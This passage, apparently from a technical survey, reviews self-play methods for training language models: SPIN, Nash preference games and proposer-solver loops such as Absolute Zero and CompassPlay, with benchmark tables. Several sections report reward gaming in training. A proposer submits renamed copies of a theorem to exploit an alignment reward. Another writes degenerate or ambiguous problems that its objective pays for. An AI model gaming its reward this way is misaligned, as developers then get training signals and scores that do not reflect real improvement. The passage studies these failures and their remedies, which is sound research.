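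Their convergence theorem covers linear $\sigma$ and bounded rewards, and assumes that the model can represent the distribution behind the examples. It bounds the duality gap, the total that the two players could still gain by changing strategy, by a quantity proportional to $R_{\max}^2/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ iterations. Doubling the largest reward therefore quadruples the bound. But smaller rewards are not always better in practice, since SPIF did best with rewards limited to ±0.5 and worse with limits of ±2 or ±0.125.

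The theorem covers only the average iterate, which Li and colleagues list as a limitation. For standard SPIN, however, they prove that the KL divergence from the examples to the latest model shrinks at every iteration if $\lambda$ is at least 1 and training solves each iteration exactly. A real run makes a few passes over a finite dataset, so it may not solve each iteration exactly.

### What the later variants improved

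Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, instead attribute SPIN's instability to the two terms of $g$ cancelling as the model's answers come to resemble the examples. If the answers are identical to the examples, the loss is $\log 2$ whatever the weights. A constant loss has no gradient, so it neither moves the weights nor counteracts updates from other, noisier pairs.

SPACE scores each answer separately, as a classifier would when deciding whether it came from the examples or the model. With equal numbers of both and $r=\log(p_\theta/p_{\theta_t})$, the loss is

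$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-r(y)}}-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{r(y')}}$$

When the two answers are identical, the SPACE loss is lowest at $r=0$, which leaves the answer's probability unchanged. Wang and colleagues prove that a model stays at the data distribution once it reaches it. They also found that SPIN lowered the probability of the example answers during training, and that the gap between these and the model's own answers widened only because the model's own answers lost probability faster. SPACE raised the probability of the example answers.

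Over five iterations on Mistral-7B, SPACE raised the average score on ten benchmarks from 48.42 to 52.43, while SPIN's average peaked at 49.33 in the third iteration and ended at 48.57. On GSM8K, SPIN lowered the original model's score from 37.68 to 34.70, while SPACE raised it to 46.02.

Li and colleagues later tested all of these methods on three models, using 50,000 UltraChat examples and five random seeds. The table averages their scores on four benchmarks of knowledge and commonsense reasoning, with three iterations for each self-play method:

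| Model | Original | Supervised fine-tuning | SPIN | SPACE | SPIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.2 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.7 | 66.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.2 | 64.3 | 64.5 | 64.8 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.9 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 73.6 | 74.0 |

SPIN performs about the same as supervised fine-tuning here, which casts doubt on the large advantage reported in the original paper. SPIF scores highest on every model, but on the largest it beats supervised fine-tuning by less than one point. On GSM8K, it raised Qwen3-4B from 84.91 to 88.55, compared with 86.31 for SPIN and 87.24 for SPACE. In a six-iteration run, SPIF's gains levelled off after the third iteration. The variants make imitation more stable but don't remove the limit on its performance.

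### Preferences that no single reward can represent

Imitation needs examples of good answers. Learning from comparisons needs only a judge who can say which of two answers is better. The usual reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which each answer has one score and the probability that $y$ beats $y'$ depends only on the difference:

$$P(y\succ y'\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}$$

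Suppose three equally large groups of users rank three answers to the same question:

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short answer | Worked example | Full derivation |
| 2 | Worked example | Full derivation | Short answer |
| 3 | Full derivation | Short answer | Worked example |

Even if every user ranks the answers consistently, two thirds can prefer the short answer to the worked example, two thirds the worked example to the derivation, and two thirds the derivation to the short answer. No scalar reward can represent these majority preferences, because it would have to score each answer above the next all the way around the cycle. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons gives the answers equal rewards and predicts an even split for every pair. Reinforcement learning on those rewards with a KL penalty would then leave the policy the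 same as the reference model.

Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback in 2023 to handle such intransitive preferences. As Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, it treats the probability of being preferred as the payoff of a two-player game and seeks the policy

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

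The two players' winning probabilities add up to 1, so subtracting one half from each makes the game zero-sum. In the example, every payoff is then 1/6, −1/6 or 0. This is rock-paper-scissors with smaller payoffs, and its equilibrium is the same even mix. In general, a Nash policy wins at least half the time, on average, against any other policy. If one answer beats all the others, the Nash policy always gives that answer, just as a policy trained on a scalar reward without a penalty would.

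Many implementations modify the game by adding a KL penalty that grows as a player's policy diverges from a fixed reference model. This modified game has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy.

### Three update rules

In practice the model plays against itself. It samples answers, and a judge, typically another language model, compares them. Self-play preference optimization (SPPO), from Wu and colleagues in 2024, first estimates how often each sampled answer beats the current policy $\pi_k$. In the form that Li and colleagues give, the next policy minimises

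$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_k}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_k(y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}\left(P(y\succ\pi_k\mid x)-\frac12\right)\right]^2$$

Under SPPO, an answer that wins more than half the time gains probability in proportion to its margin. This is the multiplicative-weights update, apart from how it treats the normalising constant. With exact updates, the policy would therefore spiral outwards in the three-answer example, so SPPO's guarantee covers only the average policy.

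Iterative Nash policy optimization (INPO) avoids estimating win rates. It samples two answers, asks the judge for a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$, and minimises the squared difference between the two sides of

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)}\approx w\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}+(1-w)\log\frac{\pi_k(y_w)}{\pi_k(y_l)}+\frac{1}{2\eta}$$

The new policy starts from a combination of the reference model and the current policy, with weight $w$ on the reference, and then favours the winner by a fixed amount. Over many comparisons, these amounts average out to reflect how often each answer wins. INPO is designed to find the equilibrium of the penalised game, so the penalty for moving away from the reference can stop the spiral but introduces some bias.

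Chen, Zhou and colleagues studied optimistic multiplicative weights (OMWU), which has no reference model. Let $u(\pi)$ list every answer's probability of beating $\pi$, minus one half. Each round has a trial step and a real step, both starting from the current policy $\pi_t$:

$$\tilde\pi_{t+1}\propto\pi_t\,e^{\eta u(\tilde\pi_t)},\qquad \pi_{t+1}\propto\pi_t\,e^{\eta u(\tilde\pi_{t+1})}$$

The trial step uses the payoffs from the previous trial as a forecast. The real step then uses the payoffs against the policy that the trial produced, so the update responds to the policy expected next.

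| Method | Main assumption | What approaches equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| SPPO | The judge's win rates are accurate and training solves each update | The average policy |
| INPO | Sampling finds the answers that matter | The latest policy, in the penalised game, if updates are exact |
| OMWU | Some equilibrium gives every answer positive probability, and the payoff of every answer is available | The latest policy, in the original game |

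### What the full-support condition requires

OMWU's last iterate can converge arbitrarily slowly in general, but Chen, Zhou and colleagues proved that if some equilibrium gives every answer positive probability (full support), the distance to equilibrium eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. At that rate, each tenfold reduction in error takes only a fixed number of extra updates. MPO and EGPO, two other methods with last-iterate guarantees, need roughly 100 and 10 times as many total updates, respectively, for the same reduction.

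That number depends on the smallest probability in the equilibrium, $\varepsilon$. The guaranteed rate is proportional to $\varepsilon^3$, so halving the smallest probability cuts the rate by a factor of eight. This is far better than the previous bound, which fell exponentially in $1/\varepsilon$. With ten answers and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the previous bound contains a factor of about $10^{-60}$, compared with about $10^{-4}$ in the new one.

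The faster phase begins only after a burn-in period, during which answers that have become very rare become common again. If an answer's probability has fallen to two in a billion and it earns a payoff of 0.1 per round, this takes about 200 updates with a step size of 1. A language model learning from samples would probably not produce the answer in that time.

The full-support condition, which Chen, Zhou and colleagues call natural, is very strong for language. They show that under this condition every answer must win exactly half the time against an equilibrium policy. This holds for the three answers in the cycle, but it cannot hold for every possible string of text, because a judge would almost always prefer a sensible reply to a random string. The theorem could still describe a small set of plausible answers to one prompt.

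The experiments were also small, using games with 10 answers when the program stored each probability directly and 100 when a neural network produced the probabilities. OMWU converged in the smaller games and did best in the larger ones, while methods with a KL penalty levelled off at an error set by the size of the penalty. SPPO failed to converge, perhaps because its inner optimisation had only ten steps per round. Chen, Zhou and colleagues lacked the resources to test OMWU on a language model.

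### When sampling misses the decisive answers

Most convergence results treat the preferences as known. But in practice a developer has to learn them by asking the judge, and the current policy determines which answers the judge sees. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) constructed a game in which this makes the number of samples INPO needs grow at least as fast as $e^{1/(4\beta)}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty.

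For $\beta=0.1$ that factor is about 12, but for $\beta=0.01$ it is 72 billion. At $\beta=0.01$, their bound implies at least a 90% chance that every policy is still a constant distance from equilibrium after 1.8 billion samples. This is a worst case and need not describe ordinary prompts, but it shows a second drawback of a weak penalty. Weakening the penalty reduces the bias towards the reference model, but it can make training depend on answers that the reference model almost never gives.

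Their alternative, ENPO, adds an explorer policy chosen to expose parts of the game that earlier samples covered poorly. It also adds a term that favours the model's recent answers, which keeps the exploration from destabilising the updates. Under their assumptions, including a finite set of candidate policies, the number of samples no longer grows exponentially. A practical version, which approximates the search for the explorer, outperformed the other preference methods they tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the same amount of compute. The proof covers the exact procedure and doesn't automatically apply to the approximation.

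### More than two players

A policy that wins half the time against any opponent may still serve many users badly. If 51% of users prefer answer A and 49% prefer B, the Nash policy always gives A, so a user who asks for ten answers gets ten copies of A. Cai and Zheng (2026) prove in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* that, for any number of samples, there are cases where the Nash policy cannot guarantee a win rate meaningfully above one half, even though the user can pick the best sample.

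One proposal is a game with $k+1$ players, in which a player wins when a user prefers its answer to all the others. If every player uses the same equilibrium policy, $k$ samples from that policy win at least $k/(k+1)$ of the time against any single answer. That is two thirds for two samples and 90% for nine, and no method can guarantee more in general. To achieve this, the policy must keep giving some answers that only a minority prefers.

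The two-player guarantees do not generally extend to games with more players. With three players, low regret need not bring the average policies close to equilibrium even if the payoffs sum to zero, because any two-player game becomes zero-sum if a passive third player absorbs the difference. Convergence therefore requires some special feature of the game. Cai and Zheng give convergence guarantees for self-play in their games, which are symmetric. For the last iterate, they rewrite the problem as a two-player zero-sum game.

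Cai and Zheng discuss another multiplayer method, by Wu and colleagues, in which each policy maximises its average win rate against the others. The ordinary Nash policy is also an equilibrium of that game, so adding players has no theoretical advantage. Training against a varied set of opponents worked better in experiments, but it made the game asymmetric and so no longer solved the original one.

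### What moves and what stays fixed

In SPIN and its variants, each iteration replaces the losing answers and the frozen comparison model but keeps the same prompts and example answers. In SPPO and INPO, the opponent is the latest policy and the judge is fixed. INPO also keeps its reference model fixed.

One could therefore specify the target before training. For SPIN, it is the distribution behind the examples. For a preference game, it is the set of equilibria that the judge's preferences define, or the single equilibrium of the penalised game. The starting point can still matter, because if there are several equilibria and one has full support, OMWU converges to the equilibrium closest to the initial policy in KL divergence.

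A fixed target of this kind does not have to be the policy that maximises a fixed reward. SPIN's implicit reward compares the new model with the previous one, so it becomes zero when the model reaches the data distribution and stops changing. In the three-answer cycle, every answer earns the same payoff against the equilibrium policy, and the even mix is better than any other only because an opponent could exploit the others.

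The target itself would change if the developers retrained the judge or replaced the examples during the run. Chen, Deng and colleagues suggest a changing target distribution as a way to exceed SPIN's performance limit, and Wang and colleagues note that neither SPIN nor SPACE was designed for a changing target.

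## Models that write and solve their own training problems

In SPIN and the preference games, the prompts came from outside the training loop, but a language model can also write its own. One role, the proposer, writes problems and another, the solver, answers them. Most versions reward both roles during training. Developers want this because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs many checkable problems, which people are slow to write. The solver then trains on problems that change as the proposer learns.

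### One round of training

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one model in both roles on small Python programs. Each problem consists of a program, an input and the resulting output. Suppose the proposer writes a program that squares a number and returns the remainder after division by 7, and chooses 12 as the input. Python runs it and returns 4. The training program can turn material like this into three kinds of question:

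- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input that fits. Here 2 is as good an answer as 12, because the training program runs the solver's input instead of comparing it with the original.
- In induction, it sees half of a set of inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes a program that must also get the hidden half right.

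A round has four steps:

1. The proposer sees a few earlier problems and an instruction to write a different one.
2. Python runs the proposed program. The training program rejects the problem if the code fails, uses packages that could damage the system, or gives different outputs on two runs. This filter is the data gate.
3. The solver attempts the problem several times, and Python checks each attempt.
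4. Both roles receive rewards, and an update changes the weights they share.

The basic solver reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a fraction $s$ of the attempts succeed, the proposer receives

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}1-s & \text{if } 0<s<1\\ 0 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1\end{cases}$$

If 2 of 8 attempts solve a problem, $s$ is 0.25. The two successful attempts each get a reward of 1, the other six get 0, and the proposer gets 0.75. GRPO compares the rewards of attempts at a single problem, whereas Zhao and colleagues compare each reward with the average for the same role and kind of question. They also change the reward for a well-formatted wrong answer from 0 to −0.5, and give −1 for bad formatting.

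The proposer gets no reward for a problem that every attempt solves, because the solver would learn little from it, or for one that no attempt solves, because it may be impossible. Between these extremes, harder problems bring a higher reward. The difficulty that maximizes the expected reward depends partly on the number of attempts. If each of $n$ attempts succeeds independently with probability $p$, the proposer's expected reward is $(1-p)-(1-p)^n$. With 8 attempts this is highest when $p$ is about 0.26, very close to the case just worked through. With 64 attempts it is highest when $p$ is about 0.06. Adding attempts to measure difficulty more accurately therefore also pushes the proposer towards harder problems.

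Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-R0*, used a flatter reward to train models to call software tools. Their proposer earns the full difficulty reward for any solve rate between 25% and 75%, with a smooth decline on either side:

| Successful attempts out of 8 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | 0 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Tool-R0 | 0 | 0.58 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.11 |

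The plateau makes the reward less sensitive to luck. A problem with a true solve rate of one half will often be solved three or five times in eight attempts instead of four, and Tool-R0 gives the same reward in each case.

### Execution, voting and proof

A model that writes its own training problems still needs a signal of whether its answers are correct. Chen, Wang and Qu's survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) ranks these signals by strength, from formal verifiers down to a model's assessment of itself, and finds that demonstrated self-improvement roughly follows this order.

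Python execution is a strong check on answers, provided that the program always gives the same output. Zhao and colleagues started their main experiments with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparison model, trained on 57,000 curated problems, scored 48.6. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where the average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although every training problem involved code.

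The gain depended heavily on the starting model, from 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 13.2 for a 14-billion-parameter one. Llama-3.1-8B, from a different model family, gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from ordinary reinforcement learning on curated problems. It also occasionally produced reasoning that Zhao and colleagues flagged as a safety concern. "Zero data" describes only the post-training stage. The Qwen models had already learned much about code and mathematics from human-written text, and self-play may mainly have made that knowledge easier to use.

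Many problems have answers that cannot be checked by running a program. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of one base model, a Challenger and a Solver, and trains them separately. The Challenger is rewarded for writing problems near the limit of the Solver's ability, and a majority vote among the Solver's own answers determines which answer is treated as correct. Qwen3-4B-Base gained 6.49 points on mathematics benchmarks and 7.54 on general reasoning. The paper also reports general-reasoning gains of 3.81 points for Qwen3-8B-Base and 3.65 for OctoThinker-3B after three iterations.

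Voting works only when the most common answer is usually right. If five of eight attempts agree on a wrong answer and the other three are correct, training rewards the five wrong attempts. The proposer's reward makes this more likely because it favors problems that divide the solver's attempts, and the majority answer is least reliable on those problems.

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses formal proof to check solutions. The proposer writes a specification, a mathematical statement of which inputs a program must accept and what must be true of its output. The solver writes a program in Rust, along with the proof material that the verifier, Verus, needs. If Verus accepts the result, the program meets the specification for every permitted input, whereas unit tests check only the inputs someone chose to include.

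However, Verus can reject a correct program because it fails to find the proof. An algorithm such as GRPO would then make the solver less likely to produce that program. Wilf and colleagues avoid this by training the solver only on accepted programs. They do not update the proposer's weights. Instead, they prompt it with earlier specifications, labelled easy, medium, hard or impossible according to the solver's current pass rate, and ask for a new one at a stated level.

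Training started from 274 specifications and a 3-billion-parameter model. On a separate set of verified programming problems adapted from the benchmark MBPP, the solver's first attempt succeeded 25.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% after training on the starting specifications alone. On a set adapted from HumanEval, the figures were 16.2% and 11.0%. Running the method directly on the MBPP specifications, without solutions, raised the MBPP success rate to 36.8%, which is 9.6 times the baseline's 3.8%. That ratio somewhat overstates the improvement, because the baseline did worse than prompting without any training, which achieved 6.5%.

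A proof also doesn't show that the problem is a good one. For example, a program that always returns an empty list meets a specification that requires only a sorted list as output. The Verus filter checks that new specifications are well formed, but not whether they are worth solving.

These results show that useful training is possible with all three graders, at least for a few iterations and on small models. They do not establish which grader is best, because the three groups used different models and benchmarks.

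### What training the proposer adds

A solver might improve simply because it practises on many new problems, whether or not anyone trains the proposer. *CompassPlay* includes a useful comparison. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a new proposer reward and tests it against Absolute Zero's difficulty reward and against a run that rewards only the solver. All three use Qwen2.5-Coder-7B for both roles:

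| Training | Coding average | Mathematics average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| Solver only | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Absolute Zero's difficulty reward | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| CompassPlay | 58.4 | 50.4 |

Training the proposer for difficulty added about two points in coding and nothing in mathematics. The solver-only figures come from one run and the other trained results from three, so small differences are weak evidence. The untrained proposer also still changed somewhat as the solver trained, because the two shared weights.

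Acikgoz and colleagues ran a cleaner version of this test by freezing the proposer. Tool-R0 raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 24.9 to 47.8 on five tool-use benchmarks, and to 41.7 with the proposer frozen. Most of the gain therefore came from practice on machine-written problems, and about a quarter came from training the proposer.

*CompassPlay* changes the reward because solve rate measures how hard a problem is but not which skill it exercises. A word puzzle and an algebra problem could both have a solve rate of 25%, and Absolute Zero would give the proposer a reward of 0.75 for either, even if only one helped with the developer's goal.

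The new method starts with a small set of reference problems that represent the goal. In the coding experiment these were 32 mathematics problems with known solutions, which the proposer never saw. Let $L_{\text{ref}}$ be the solver's loss on them, $g_{\text{ref}}$ the gradient of that loss, and $g$ the gradient of its loss on a correct solution to a proposed problem. After a small training step of size $\eta$ on the proposed problem, the reference loss falls by approximately

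$$L_{\text{ref}}(\theta)-L_{\text{ref}}(\theta-\eta g)\approx\eta\,\langle g,g_{\text{ref}}\rangle$$

The inner product depends on the length of $g$ as well as its direction. If $g_{\text{ref}}$ is $(1,0)$, a problem with gradient $(2,2)$ scores 2 and one with gradient $(1,0)$ scores 1, even though the second gradient points in exactly the same direction as $g_{\text{ref}}$. *CompassPlay* therefore uses the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which gives these problems 0.71 and 1. A problem still earns no alignment reward if every attempt solves it or none does.

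An alternative called SOAR measures learning directly by training a temporary copy of the solver on each group of problems and checking whether it improves. In the *CompassPlay* experiments, 20 steps of a reimplemented SOAR took 109 GPU-hours, while 200 steps of CompassPlay took 95. CompassPlay's gradients still add computation, since 200 steps with Absolute Zero's reward took only 71 GPU-hours. When CompassPlay and Absolute Zero were both stopped at 60 hours, their scores were nearly equal, and at 69 hours CompassPlay led by about one point or less. Its larger lead at the end of training therefore came partly from extra computation.

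The proposer could also exploit the new reward. In another experiment, separate models wrote and proved theorems in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. The reference was a theorem that the solver had already proved and the proposer could see. The proposer learned to return the same theorem with different names, whose proof had a similar gradient. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible proposals were close copies. Multiplying the reward by one minus the overlap in wording brought this below 0.5%. With that correction, the method proved as many target theorems in 93 iterations as the difficulty reward did in 150, but the final totals were close, at 2,031 and 2,010 out of 3,323. Each method had one run.

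### Training without a data gate

A proposer can also damage training by writing problems that have no definite answer. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied this by varying the rewards and the gate separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base as both proposer and solver for up to 700 steps.

The solver received either a grounded reward, which compares each answer with the output of the executed program, or a self-consistency reward, which compares the answers with each other. Under the self-consistency reward, an answer that appears in 12 of 16 attempts earns 0.75 whether or not it is correct. The proposer earned one minus the solve rate, which the training program calculated against either the executed output or the output the proposer had claimed. The gate, when on, limited the training pool to problems whose programs ran and gave the same output twice. Without it,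 every readable proposal entered the pool.

Pu and colleagues ran seven of the eight possible combinations on two tasks. One task was to predict the output of a Python program. The other used a small invented language with fifteen operators and two whole-number variables, in which every accepted expression has exactly one whole-number value. They designed this language to rule out ambiguous outputs, unreliable execution and prior familiarity as causes of collapse.

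| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Gate | Coding accuracy | Accuracy in the invented language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executed output | Executed output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Executed output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Executed output | Executed output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Claimed output | Executed output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
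| Executed output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Before training, accuracy was about 0.14 in coding and 0.53 in the invented language. On the coding task, every run with the gate improved, while every run without it ended below 0.01. The gated runs also improved at predicting inputs and writing code, and the ungated runs collapsed on both.

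The gate ensures only that a stable answer exists, without giving the solver the correct answer. With the gate, a solver rewarded only for agreeing with itself reached 0.67, close to the 0.71 of the fully grounded run. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from the model more reliably giving its most common answer in the expected format.

Without the gate, even a solver with a grounded reward failed on Python. The proposer began to write programs whose output depended on random ordering, the display of decimal numbers or side effects, and the pool filled with problems that nobody could answer reliably. Such programs cannot exist in the invented language. There, the two grounded solvers without the gate scored 0.50 and 0.58, neither clearly different from the baseline of 0.53, since the standard error with 150 test problems is about 0.04. The two self-consistency solvers fell well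 below the baseline.

Ambiguous problems explain why the grounded solvers stopped learning from Python, but it is less clear why their accuracy fell so far below the starting point. Updates to the proposer may have contributed, since the proposer and solver share weights.

### How a solver comes to agree on wrong answers

Under the self-consistency reward, training can push all the solver's attempts towards one answer, whether or not it is correct. Pu and colleagues call this end state a self-consistent attractor. Suppose 12 of 16 attempts give the same wrong answer and 4 are correct. The wrong answers earn 0.75 each and the correct ones 0.25. The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation about 0.22, so GRPO gives each wrong answer an advantage of +0.58 and each correct one −1.73, which penalises correct answers more strongly than it reinforces wrong ones. When all 16 attempts agree, every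 advantage is zero, so the solver's reward can no longer correct a wrong answer.

Pu and colleagues tracked the difference between the solver's self-consistency reward and its real accuracy. On the coding task without the gate, the difference rose to about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, meaning the solver's answers agreed almost completely but were almost all wrong. With the gate on, the difference stayed low even when both rewards were ungrounded.

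When Pu and colleagues ran a self-consistency solver without a gate, collapse came sooner if the proposer's reward used the executed output. They call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They argue that a better-informed proposer concentrates on clean, well-structured programs, and that a solver rewarded for agreement can reach a consensus most easily on these, so it arrives at a wrong consensus faster.

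The evidence for this explanation is thin, because it rests on how quickly single runs collapsed, and Pu and colleagues report no repeats. In the invented language, the run with the better-informed proposer finished better, at 0.38 against 0.18. They also state that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous problems, which fits poorly with the idea that clean ones speed up the collapse. Another possible explanation, suggested by the reward formula, is that the proposer's reward stops distinguishing good problems from bad ones. Once the solver is almost always wrong, a proposer scored against the executed output gets a reward of nearly 1 for every problem.

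### Letting some invalid problems through

Pu and colleagues then changed the gate to admit each invalid problem with probability $\varepsilon$, while still admitting every valid one. In these runs, neither the proposer's nor the solver's reward used the executed output.

| Leak rate $\varepsilon$ | What happened on the coding task |
|---|---|
| 0 | Accuracy 0.674; training reward exceeded true accuracy by 0.16 |
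| 0.05 | Accuracy 0.668; that difference rose to 0.44 |
| 0.20 | Accuracy 0.651 |
| 0.40 | Accuracy 0.004 |

The training measurements deteriorated long before test accuracy did. At a leak rate of 0.40, the model had lost the ability it was being trained on, but its average over a broader mix of tests was 0.329, still slightly above its starting value of 0.313. A developer who watched only that average would have missed the collapse.

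The share of invalid problems in the pool depends on both the leak rate and how often the proposer writes invalid problems. At a leak rate of 0.40, about 29% of admitted problems are invalid if half the proposals are invalid, and about 78% if 90% of them are. A proposer that drifts towards invalid problems can therefore make the same leak rate much more harmful.

A final run kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then continued with a leak rate of 0.05. Its accuracy matched that of the strict run until step 400, then fell to 0.420 at step 450, compared with 0.674 for the strict run. Oddly, the same leak did almost no harm when it was present from the start. Either a late leak is worse than an early one or results vary considerably between runs, and without repeats there is no way to tell which.

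### Gates or rewards

Pu and colleagues conclude that stability depends on the data and that better rewards cannot replace a strict gate. They describe most earlier work as treating collapse as a problem of reward design and proposing changes such as penalties for overconfident errors. He, Zuo and colleagues argued in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) that rewards based on a model's own confidence succeed when that confidence goes with correctness and fail otherwise. On that account, collapse happens because the model was already confident in wrong answers before training.

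The experiment doesn't rule out a large role for the reward. The proposer's reward was one minus the solve rate, and Pu and colleagues' formula does not include Absolute Zero's rule of giving zero for problems that no attempt solves. The proposer therefore got the maximum reward for an unpredictable program. Adding the rule would remove part of the incentive to write such programs, though the proposer would still get 0.75 for a program whose output matched a guess a quarter of the time. Pu and colleagues did not test this modified reward, Tool-R0's plateau or a relevance score without the gate. Their result shows that checking answers against execution was not enough on Python, but it doesn't show that no reward could be enough.

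Some failures also pass a validity gate. The renamed theorems in the *CompassPlay* experiment were real theorems with valid proofs. Bailey, Wen and colleagues had a similar problem in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026). According to Pu and colleagues, the proposer in that work learned to write degenerate problems that exploited its training objective. The remedy was a third role, the Guide, which scores each problem for relevance. As *CompassPlay* describes it, the proposer's reward is the Guide's score multiplied by one minus the solve rate, so an irrelevant problem earns little reward even if it is hard.

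A gate can also be part of the reward. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a model write planning and scheduling problems for optimisation software. The proposer's reward is the product of three factors: whether the problem is valid, whether the proposer's own code finds the right optimum, and how closely the problem's parts depend on each other. An invalid problem therefore earns nothing. They report that this reward worked better than one based on solve rate.

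The two explanations mostly concern different faults. A validity gate removes problems with no dependable answer, while the proposer's reward influences which valid problems it writes. In Tool-R0, replacing the smooth difficulty reward with sharp cut-offs lowered performance by 3.7 points and removing it entirely lowered performance by 4.3, but neither change caused a collapse. The case for the gate is strong for Python programs and rewards like those that Pu and colleagues used. Their results for one 4-billion-parameter model do not establish how much a better reward could help in other settings.

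### How long the gains last

Training can remain stable but stop improving the model. In Pu and colleagues' fully grounded coding run with the gate on, the solver learned rapidly for about 160 steps while the proposer supplied new problems. It then improved more slowly until about step 440 as it reused old problems, and stagnated after that. Late in a gated run, fewer than 1% of proposals qualified for the pool. Loosening the gate didn't help, because there were too few new problems of suitable difficulty. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding problems from outside.

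Acikgoz and colleagues usually ran Tool-R0 for three iterations. When they extended it to five, the smaller models typically peaked around the third and then levelled off or declined slightly, while a 3-billion-parameter model kept improving. They describe the levelling off as consistent with a "Nash-like equilibrium". Scores would also level off if the proposer stopped producing new kinds of problems or the solver reached the limit of its capacity, and flat benchmark scores cannot distinguish between these explanations.

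Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, found a similar pattern with EasyRL, a method that reuses data the model has labelled itself. By the third iteration, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had improved from 37.1 to 40.3 and the 7-billion-parameter version from 45.3 to 50.6. Further training helped little or reduced performance, which they attribute to errors accumulating in the labels.

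Self-play can keep improving a model after three iterations. *MM-Zero* (2026), which uses self-play on images and text, reports that Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct rose from 50.7% to 54.1% on visual mathematics after three iterations and to 56.6% after five. The amount of training in an iteration also differs between methods, so it is hard to compare how many iterations each method takes to stop improving.

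Using separate weights for writing and solving problems may help in some settings. When Acikgoz and colleagues used one set of weights for both roles, performance fell by 17.4 points, the largest drop in their tests, which they attribute to conflicting updates. But Absolute Zero and the optimisation method of Jiang and colleagues both improved with shared weights. Jiang and colleagues consider sharing an advantage because practice in one role can improve the other.

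### Which failures need a changing proposer

Several of these failures could also happen with a fixed set of problems:

| Failure | Possible with fixed problems? | What a changing proposer can add |
|---|---|---|
| The solver agrees on wrong answers | Yes, if its reward is agreement | Problems on which agreement comes sooner |
| Ambiguous problems make a sound grader useless | Yes, if the set contains enough of them | More such problems, if failure by the solver pays |
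| The solver runs out of useful problems | Yes | New problems that postpone this for a while |
| The proposer copies problems it has seen | No | The failure itself |

The wrong consensus doesn't depend on the proposer, since the calculation with 16 attempts uses only one problem and the solver's answers to it. A changing proposer matters most when its mistakes feed back into its own training. For example, if it writes a few ambiguous problems and the solver fails them, the proposer receives a reward for those failures and writes more ambiguous problems.

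Pu and colleagues believe that this feedback made their system unusually sensitive to noise. They compare their results with a theorem by Rad and colleagues, which applies to training on fixed problems. Under that theorem, learning should become harmful only when the checker does worse than chance. The leaky gate used by Pu and colleagues always did better than chance, yet training collapsed at a leak rate of 0.40. The comparison is only suggestive, because the theorem concerns errors in checking answers, while the leaky gate let in problems that may have had no answer. The solver in those runs was also not learning from checked answers.

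A more direct test would be to record every problem from a collapsing run and train a fresh solver on them, with no proposer responding to it. If the fresh solver collapsed in the same way, the bad data would be enough to explain the failure, but if it did not collapse, the interaction between the proposer and solver would have to be part of the explanation. Pu and colleagues do not report such a run.

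### The solver's fixed target

In Absolute Zero, the solver, the proposer and the pool of problems all change during training, while the Python interpreter and the reward rules stay fixed. The correct answers to a given problem therefore stay the same, and a solver that answered every valid problem correctly would get the highest reward whatever the proposer did. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, no policy is best against every opponent. The proposer has no comparable target, because a problem that gives it a reward of 0.75 today will give it none once the solver gets it right every time.

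Unlike that ideal solver, a real network may forget how to solve old problems as it learns new ones. The proposer could then gain by returning to the old problems, so training could still cycle even though each problem has a fixed answer.

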